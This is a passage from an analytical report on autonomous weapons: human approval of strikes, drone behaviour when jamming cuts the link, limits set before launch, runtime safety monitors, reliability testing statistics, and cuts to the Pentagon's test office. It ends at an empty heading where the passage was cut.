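Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code while crew members reported a descending fighter.

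Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. He had approved the attack himself, with experienced soldiers and several sources of information, so the error cannot be put down to an absent or inattentive human.

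The reply shows that a fallible person can prevent many mistaken attacks, though human approval does not guarantee that an attack is correct. The table uses the same 100 proposed attacks, 26 of them mistaken, and assumes that the person misjudges one in ten of the mistaken attacks and one in ten of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Mistaken attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks that go ahead |
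|---|---|---|
| No review | 26 | 74 |
| On the loop, 12 vehicles, 16 usable seconds | 21 | 72 |
| In the loop | 3 | 67 |

Approval prevents about 18 more mistaken attacks than supervision does, but it also prevents about 6 correct ones, and other targets may escape during the delay. Even an operator in the loop who accepted half of the machine's mistakes would let only 13 go ahead, fewer than the 20 that a supervisor with perfect judgement would fail to stop in time. The benefit shrinks if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, as they would with a good decoy.

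The balance is different for missile defence, where an approval that comes a minute late is useless. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. He wants to keep the human decision in close combat on the ground, but he also thinks that software that compared his sources and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. The person and the software would then check each other, and either a doubt from the person or a contradiction flagged by the software would be enough to hold fire.

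## Lost links and limits built into the machine

Jamming is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons, but it also cuts off the supervisor, who is then out of the loop rather than on it. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A drone that operates without a control link avoids this problem and does not give away its operator's position.

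A weapon's lost-link behaviour is the set of instructions, written by people before launch, that it follows when it can no longer exchange data with its supervisor. If these instructions allow an attack, the supervisor can no longer veto it once an enemy jams the link.

### Noticing that the link is gone

A vehicle can detect a lost link only by the absence of a signal. Control stations usually send a short, regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the vehicle starts a timer whenever the heartbeat stops. If the timer runs out, the vehicle begins its lost-link behaviour.

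The length of the timer matters during an attack. In the earlier example, a drone selects a target 500 metres away, flies at 25 metres per second and can break off until the last 50 metres, which it reaches after 18 seconds. If the link fails more than 8 seconds into the approach, a 10-second timer runs out too late for the drone to break off. If the link is equally likely to fail at any moment of the 20-second approach, this happens in 60 percent of failures. A one-second timer reduces the figure to 15 percent, but it also ends attacks whenever the signal fades briefly behind a hill. Designers can use two timers, one that cancels permission to attack after one second without a signal and a much longer one that sends the drone home.

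A heartbeat shows only that the link works, not that the supervisor is watching or has approved anything.

### Six responses to a lost link

| Response | Military cost | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission ends, and the vehicle may lead the enemy to its base | Low if the vehicle can find its way |
| Loiter | The vehicle uses fuel and is exposed to enemy fire | Low until the fuel runs out |
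| Land | The enemy may capture the vehicle | Depends on what is below, and on whether the weapon is still live |
| Continue without attacking | The vehicle may be lost, but it can still gather information | Low |
| Continue and attack | Least of the six | Highest, because nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Disarm | The attack is lost | Lowest, if the safety mechanism works |

Disarming can accompany any of the first four responses. A reusable aircraft has the most options. Many one-way drones cannot return or land, so when they break off an attack they have to come down somewhere with their explosive aboard.

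If every drone responds cautiously to a lost link, for example by flying home, an enemy can defeat the whole force with a jammer. To return, a drone also needs a reliable estimate of its position. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its link and then fed it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

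Lost-link behaviour also depends on software, which can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy said that a software fault had stopped the aircraft from following its lost-link programme. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers, which had stopped responding over Afghanistan and was heading for the border.

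"Continue and attack" covers two cases. After losing its link, a drone may finish attacking a target that an operator had already marked, as in last-mile autonomy, or it may select and attack a new one. The Pentagon's 2012 directive prohibited the second case for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The first case is still risky because a bus may pull up beside the target after the operator marks it, but the risk lasts for seconds instead of hours.

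Descriptions of what a machine does under jamming often leave unclear whether it has permission to attack. According to Hindustan Times, a researcher on the Chinese test of more than 200 drones described an algorithm that lets them plan their own flight paths when jammed. That covers navigation but doesn't establish whether the jammed drones have permission to attack.

The earlier example of 100 proposed attacks, 26 of them mistaken, gives an estimate of the effect of forbidding attacks when the link is lost. With a working link, a supervisor of 12 vehicles let 21 mistaken and 72 correct attacks go ahead. Suppose jamming cuts the link in half of the attacks. If the drones attack anyway, about 23 mistaken and 73 correct attacks go ahead. If they hold fire, about 10 mistaken and 36 correct attacks go ahead. The ban prevents more than half of the mistaken attacks, but it also prevents half of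 the correct ones, and the share of attacks that hit the right target barely changes.

### Cables and relays

An army can avoid the choice by keeping the operator connected to the drone. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. These drones unwind a thin glass cable that carries video and commands as light. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, and neither the drone nor the operator has to transmit radio signals. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can approve or abandon the attack at the last moment.

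The fibre-optic cable limits the drone's range, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres, and the weight of the spool reduces the battery and explosive load the drone can carry. Trees, wires and the drone's own propellers can snag or cut the cable, and a cable on the ground may lead the enemy back to the operator. Fibre also does not ease the shortage of operators.

In a mesh network, nearby drones relay each other's signals, so a message can travel around a hill or a jammed area. Russia began using such networks in 2025 and relied on them more after February 2026, when SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals.

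A long chain of relays is fragile. If each of five links works 95 percent of the time, the chain works 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). With a second, independent chain, at least one would work 95 percent of the time, but one strong jammer can break both at once. Each relay's transmissions also help the enemy find it. Relays add delay as well. If they add one second in each direction, a supervisor with 16 usable seconds has 14 left.

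Cables break and relays get shot down, so both kinds of drone still need a lost-link behaviour.

### Limits set before launch

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people entered before launch remains relevant to who is liable for the strike. Those inputs can limit the area and time in which the weapon may attack, the class of target and the number of attacks.

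Armies already work this way with people. In mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes building human authority over military robots on this model. It lists four functions of mission command: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can complete the first three before launch, but the fourth needs a communications link. A platoon that finds a village full of refugees can recognise that its orders no longer fit, whereas a drone will do so only if someone anticipated the situation and its software can detect it.

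Limits on area and time mainly reduce the number of wrong objects the weapon can encounter. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and the software mistakes 0.13 percent of them for targets, the rate at the high threshold in the recognition example. In one hour it makes 0.26 mistakes on average, with a 23 percent chance of at least one. In eight hours it makes 2.1 mistakes on average, with an 88 percent chance of at least one. A time limit also makes the commander's information less likely to be out of date, since a road that was empty of civilians at dawn may carry an evacuation convoy by noon.

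A limit on the class of target helps most with classes that are almost always military, such as air-defence radars, and much less with trucks. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a repeating fault, though it does not make any single attack more accurate.

A weapon's ability to obey a limit depends on what it has to measure. A time limit needs a clock and a limit on the number of attacks needs a counter, and an enemy can hardly disturb either from outside. An area limit requires the weapon to know its position correctly, and a limit on target types requires it to recognise targets correctly. A time limit can partly stand in for an area limit, because a drone that flies at 25 metres per second and disarms after ten minutes cannot attack more than 15 kilometres from its starting point, even if it is lost. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would extend this to 21 kilometres.

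### The test near Bakhmut

One reported attack relied almost entirely on an area limit. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine. A notice by the Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), dates the test to two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* ("Autonomous drones without a pilot destroy occupiers in Ukraine for the first time").

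In his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they searched in "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and said that a Ukrainian unit had run it, according to another Ukrainian outlet, Holovne v Ukraini, in *Без оператора і без зв'язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that no recording of the attack exists and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The number of drones, the absence of a link, the software's role and the deaths therefore all rest on his second-hand account. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the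 deaths as established and cites New Scientist and Ars Technica, but these repeat the same claim and add no evidence. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test around mid-2024, while both Ukrainian outlets place it during counter-offensive operations, and Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy's account calls for caution because a drone maker gains from a reputation for advanced software. But he described a use of force that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids, and he said nobody had used the system more widely. The technology he described is plausible, given what investigators found after the Zaporizhzhia strike. The later inspection is weak evidence of the result, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front. It could not show how many drones missed, or whether any of the dead were already wounded or trying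 to surrender when they were hit.

Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the drones were firmly limited to one area, and to ten attacks if each drone could strike once, but there was hardly any limit on the class of target. Civilians were protected mainly by the choice of a place where few remained. Kokhanovskyy also said that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax its ban. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

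### Monitor, switch and backup controller

Setting a limit does not ensure that the machine will obey it, especially if a neural network does the steering. Runtime assurance addresses this with a second, much simpler piece of software that can overrule the first. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement. A primary controller, which can be a person or complex software, flies the vehicle. A monitor checks each command, a backup controller always has a safe manoeuvre ready, and a switch chooses between the two. Many times a second, the following happens:

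1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup manoeuvre could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

*Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example of a comparable design. A complex controller flies the aircraft efficiently, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the flight conditions that the older design could handle.

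Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, and they do not have to repeat the work when the primary controller changes. This is a large advantage for drones whose software changes every few weeks. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly.

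### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-proven example of a built-in limit is in a piloted aircraft, the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

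In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force began to install the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the counts probably differ because one is older. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and each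 save involves a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to make when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when the pilot was disoriented.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The laboratory that developed Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, says it can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Together the figures suggest that the system could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but the 98 percent is the laboratory's estimate, not a comparison of crashes before and after the system was introduced.

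The design requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to pull up and set the system to act later, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

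### The safe set and the barrier

A vehicle can be inside its limits and already certain to break them. Suppose a drone flies straight towards a boundary at speed v, at a distance d, and can slow down by at most a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so engineers can define

h(x) = d − v²/(2a)

where x stands for the drone's state, here its distance and speed. The safe set contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0. At 25 metres per second, with a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 62.5 metres. At 100 metres from the boundary, h is 37.5 and the drone is safe. At 50 metres, h is −12.5. The drone has not crossed the boundary yet, but no command can now prevent it from doing so.

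A safe set is valid only if the vehicle always has an available command that keeps it inside the set. For an aircraft that cannot stop in the air, the safe end state may be a circle it can fly until its fuel runs low.

A simple switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, which can make the vehicle lurch back and forth at the boundary. A control barrier function restricts the commands earlier and more gradually. It enforces

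dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the software usually picks the one closest to what the primary controller wanted.

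For a drone that must stay above a minimum altitude and can change its vertical speed almost at once, h is its height above that minimum. With α = 0.1 per second, the drone may descend at up to 20 metres per second when it is 200 metres above the minimum, at up to 5 metres per second when it is 50 metres above, and not at all at the minimum. A heavier aircraft takes time to level out, so its h must also include its rate of descent, as the braking example includes speed.

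*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a variant of this idea on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gave the backup more weight as h approached zero. Over five flights and 14 tests, pilots tried to break through an altitude floor, a ceiling and a geofence. The software kept the aircraft within all three limits. In separate tests, a small quadcopter flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour stopped before reaching a geofence.

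The limit on acceleration held less exactly. The software never commanded more than four times the force of gravity, but the aircraft briefly and slightly exceeded this because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The mathematical guarantee covers the aircraft only to the extent that the aircraft behaves like the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot pushed against it, because the team had chosen to leave the pilot some control. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety software, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

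### What a monitor cannot check

*Certified Control* requires a monitor's check to be sufficient to ensure safety before the monitor is trusted. Engineers can meet this condition for a minimum altitude because the limit is a number, the aircraft can measure its altitude, and the effect of a pull-up is predictable from physics.

For an attack, the backup is simple because the weapon can usually hold fire, but the check is hard because no sensor directly measures whether a person is a combatant or is a civilian, has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Designers could put recognition software into the monitor, but then the monitor would contain the same kind of unverified neural network that it is supposed to check. A second network might catch some of the first one's errors, but not those they share, such as when a good decoy fools both.

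A monitor can still verify some conditions for an attack. It can block the weapon's release after a set time or number of attacks, or when the heartbeat has stopped. It can also require a coded approval from an operator for each target, so that a fault in the targeting software cannot bypass the operator. It can confirm that the approval arrived, but not that the operator looked at the image. The owner can also change these settings. Auto GCAS has a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and an army under pressure could loosen a weapon's limits in the same way.

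A boundary is only as reliable as the position estimate behind it. Suppose the software places a drone 150 metres inside its permitted area, but the estimate is off by 200 metres and the drone is actually 50 metres outside. The monitor, working as designed, computes h = 150 and allows the attack.

A safety margin helps against ordinary drift but can be too large for a small area. After 10 kilometres without a position fix, a drone whose odometry drifts by 2 percent has a typical error of 200 metres. The margin used earlier, 3.09 times the typical error, is then 618 metres. In a permitted area one kilometre square, even the centre is 500 metres from the nearest edge, so the monitor would have to forbid attacks everywhere. No margin protects against spoofing or a high-confidence match to the wrong street. Armies also tend to jam satellite navigation and control links in the same places, so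 the boundary is least reliable when the supervisor is cut off from the drone.

Auto GCAS also depends on navigation data. Given a false reading of which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore barred it from acting when a system it relies on has failed, leaving the pilot to fly. A weapon without a link has nobody to take over, so its designers have to make it hold fire when its navigation data is doubtful.

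## Testing and reliability

Designers can write software that holds fire when its navigation data is doubtful, but only tests show how often it does so. The legal review of a new weapon also relies on those tests. Testers first have to decide what counts as a failure, which differs for reliability, safety and predictability.

### Reliability, safety and predictability

A system is reliable if it does what its specification requires under stated conditions. It is safe if it avoids unacceptable harm, and predictable if its users can foresee what it will do.

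A weapon can be reliable without being safe. The Patriot software that classified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003 applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were far too broad. A drone that flies home whenever its position is even slightly uncertain is fairly safe but unreliable, because it rarely completes a mission.

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained AI agents, which are programs that choose an aircraft's manoeuvres, to dodge missiles. They tested the agents on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries a crew. Aerospace America reports that on one flight, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The crew floated out of their seats, and then the aircraft dived. The manoeuvre may have been a good way to avoid the missile, but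 the crew had not expected it. A supervisor who cannot tell an odd but correct manoeuvre from a fault will sometimes stop a good attack or let a bad one continue.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

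p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing such a test without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. Short test series provide little evidence of reliability, since a drone that fails on average once in 100 flights still has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 flights without a failure.

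Singletary and colleagues flew their safety software on the X-62A in 14 tests without a failure, but those tests alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. Ukraine's September 2026 trial of drone guidance required two hits in up to three attempts, so a drone that hits half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

Three thousand trials are not feasible for a large uncrewed jet, which would need 600 days at five flights a day. They are more feasible for a one-way drone that costs $400, since 3,000 drones would cost $1.2 million, plus the cost of targets, crews and range time.

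The acceptable failure rate depends on the type of failure and the size of the fleet. At one failure per 1,000 launches, an army that launches a million drones a year would have 1,000 failures. That many missed trucks would be tolerable, but that many attacks on buses would make the weapon unusable, so testers have to count the two types separately and set a much lower limit for the second.

### Conditions outside the test

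The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of future missions. Suppose a drone always fails in fog, and 2 percent of missions take place in fog. If the testers fly only on clear days, they can record 3,000 clean trials and report a failure rate below 0.1 percent, when the true rate in service is at least 2 percent. Similarly, repeating a trial 100 times in one afternoon provides much less evidence than 100 flights on different days, because the repeats share the same light, wind and target.

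Testers can account for fog by flying the weapon in it. An enemy is harder to account for because it looks for conditions in which the weapon fails and then creates them. A decoy that appears in one of 10,000 random trials hardly affects the measured failure rate, but an enemy who learns that the decoy works can put one beside every real target.

Reliability results can quickly become outdated when conditions change, as they did for the American Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had within months cut the share of shells that hit their targets to less than 10 percent. The shell had not changed, and the earlier results were presumably accurate for the conditions of the time.

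Armies can have a "red team" of their own people play the enemy and attack the system with jammers, decoys and false signals. This finds weaknesses that random trials would miss. It does not give a failure rate for the next war, because nobody knows how often the real enemy will use the same tricks or different ones.

### From simulation to operational trials

Testing usually begins in simulation, where the software controls a computer model of the vehicle. Engineers can run thousands of missions overnight, and a crash damages no real equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they connect the vehicle's real computer to the simulator, which feeds it artificial sensor signals. These tests can reveal a processor that overheats or sends a command too late.

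Range trials use the real vehicle in a closed area, with a safety pilot aboard or a remote means of ending the flight. In operational trials, ordinary troops instead of the developers' engineers use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, preferably against people who are trying to defeat it. Each stage is more realistic but also more expensive than the last, so the most realistic evidence usually comes from the smallest sample.

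The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of American weapons, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible. Simulation has to cover the rest, and DOT&E wants testers to keep comparing a simulator's predictions with physical test results before they rely on the simulator for anything else.

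A simulator may get the airflow, the sensor noise or the delay between a command and the aircraft's response slightly wrong. A learned controller can depend on such errors, because behavior that works only in the simulator scores as well in training as behavior that also works in the air. Developers therefore vary the simulator's settings at random, so that the controller has to work under many slightly different conditions. James Wang, a flight test engineer on Have Remy, told Aerospace America that the hope is for the real world to fall within the range of those variations. The method does not correct for errors in properties that nobody thought to vary.

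Have Remy followed the usual sequence. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and the best moved from simple simulations to more detailed ones. The students then sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents went on to about half a dozen live flights in late 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports over 100 test points (separate planned trials within those flights) and describes the transfer from simulation as robust.

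The participants also agreed that the transfer had worked. They judged whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in the simulator, not how often they escaped, and some scenarios were impossible to survive. The missiles were simulated, so the flights tested the model of the aircraft much more than the model of the threat. The Aviationist (2026) reports that training used billions of simulated missions. By the 3/n rule, a billion missions without a failure would put an upper bound of three in a billion on the failure rate, but only inside the simulator. Evidence of how the simulator differs from real flight would still have to come from those few flights.

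### Rare cases

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Just six conditions (light, wind, terrain, target type, jamming and viewing angle) with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testers can reduce the number of trials with design of experiments, a statistical method that DOT&E recommends. A well-chosen set of 25 trials includes every pair of settings once, such as dusk with strong wind. But for any three conditions, the set covers only 25 of the 125 possible combinations, so it would probably miss a fault that appears only at dusk, over snow and from behind the target.

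Testers can stage rare events that they foresee. If a bus pulls up beside a marked target in one attack out of 10,000, waiting for this to happen on a range would take years, but testers can drive an empty bus up to the target 100 times. If the drone fails to break off the attack in 50 of those trials, the case adds 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one failure in 20,000 attacks, to the overall failure rate.

That sum requires an estimate of how often buses appear in real operations, and the estimate will be far too low if the front moves into a town. The method also works only for events that someone has thought to list. Long use in varied places is the main way to discover other events, which is one reason some people want to field weapons early.

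### Dogfights with the X-62A

The best-known test programme for AI in combat aircraft is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ACE started with simulated F-16s fighting each other. In early December 2022, less than three years after the programme began, its developers loaded their software into the X-62A and let it fly the jet, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

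In September 2023 the X-62A fought its first mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The software began with defensive manoeuvres and then attacked nose to nose, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

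These flights showed that learned software can control a fighter close to another aircraft without its safety pilots feeling they had to take over. This was an advance because air forces had kept machine learning away from flight controls. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said they chose dogfighting only as a way to start testing such software in the air.

Kohler reports no wins or losses, so the flights did not show that the software fights better than a pilot. They also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A flew without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. People locked onto the targets while the AI flew the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

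The Have Heat tests removed part of this limitation in April 2026. The X-62A carried a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat, and the AI used the pod's live data to lock onto a crewed T-38 training jet and steer towards it. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

A Lockheed Martin vice president said the tests demonstrated that the company's AI can do this "reliably". The published figures don't support that claim, because they give the number of successes but not the number of attempts. The 27 successes could have come from 27 attempts, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 11 percent, or from 54, which would mean the AI failed half the time. Following one known jet over a test range is also much easier than identifying an enemy among friendly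 aircraft and airliners. Tests with a new radar are due to resume in early 2027.

### Testing again after an update

A failure rate applies to one version of the software. If the developers change the software, failure-free trials of the old version may no longer count as evidence that the new one is reliable. The ACE team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in 21 flights. Engineers retrained the AI daily, altered the flight control software overnight and flew the result the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The 21 flights therefore tested a series of different versions, some perhaps only once. This is a sensible way to do research, but nobody could calculate the reliability of a finished product from these flights.

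The X-62A team can update the aircraft's agents quickly because it has a safety trip system, a form of runtime assurance. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team can fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness issues. If an update is bad, the safety system or the pilot takes over, but there is no comparable safeguard for target selection.

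After each update, developers normally repeat old tests to check that nothing has become worse, which is called regression testing. In Have Remy, developers used the simulator to recreate and correct behaviour from the live flights, then sent the new version back to the aircraft. A library of past failures becomes more useful with every flight, but it includes only failures that someone has noticed.

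If a drone's software changes every three weeks, proving a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each version would take 143 failure-free trials a day. Developers can run fewer trials if the system is modular. After a map update, for example, earlier recognition tests still count, provided the recognition software is unchanged and receives the same kind of data. Earlier tests of a neural network can't be reused in this way after retraining, which can alter every number in the network. A detector retrained to work better in fog may work worse at dusk. An update also reaches the whole fleet at about the same time, so an undetected error affects every drone.

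### Accidents in trials

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force and announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

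The cause was incorrect weight and balance figures, a more basic problem than any raised in the debate about AI. An autopilot uses these figures to set how strongly it moves the control surfaces, and engineers have dealt with that problem for decades. The company does not explain where the wrong figures came from, so outsiders cannot judge whether a simulator or a hardware-in-the-loop test should have caught them. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production on 17 June, less than four weeks after the announcement. That is enough time to confirm that the correction works on ordinary flights, but not to rule out other faults of the same kind in the autopilot.

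Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California in July, and that a second one had hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

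Separate tests of the boat and the autonomy software could easily miss that last cause. The collision involved two boats, so testing either one alone in open water would not have revealed the problem.

Nobody has published the number of trials without an accident, so we cannot tell from these accidents how dangerous uncrewed vehicles are. The accidents are partly evidence that testing works, since the Air Force and Navy found the faults before the vehicles carried weapons in combat.

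### Cuts to the American test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals including rifles that jammed in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run their own tests, and DOT&E checks whether their plans and conclusions are sound. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, defended this arrangement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, arguing that programme managers and manufacturers may not admit that they tested a weapon badly.

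On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that redundant functions slowed the deployment of the best systems and that the cuts will save more than $300 million a year.

Sources differ on how large the office used to be. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a defence official quoted by Military Times (2025) counted 94 staff in total. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half its staff.

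*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The loss of capacity is well documented, but the staff have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's summary identifies no weapon that failed in service because of the cuts.

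The list of weapons the office oversees has also become shorter. Members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that it fell from 265 programmes to 173 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Breaking Defense reports that the office removed 90 programmes from a list of 173. Both accounts rely on GAO, but the letter's is probably right, because taking about 90 from 265 leaves roughly 173. Some programmes came off the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them.

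New unmanned systems may be especially likely to escape scrutiny. The Pentagon can develop weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and DOT&E's list covered only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026, according to Military Times (2026). The office's staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The public can also check less, because all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter.

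The Pentagon wants more drones sooner. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones she lists cover careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

### Testing first or fielding first

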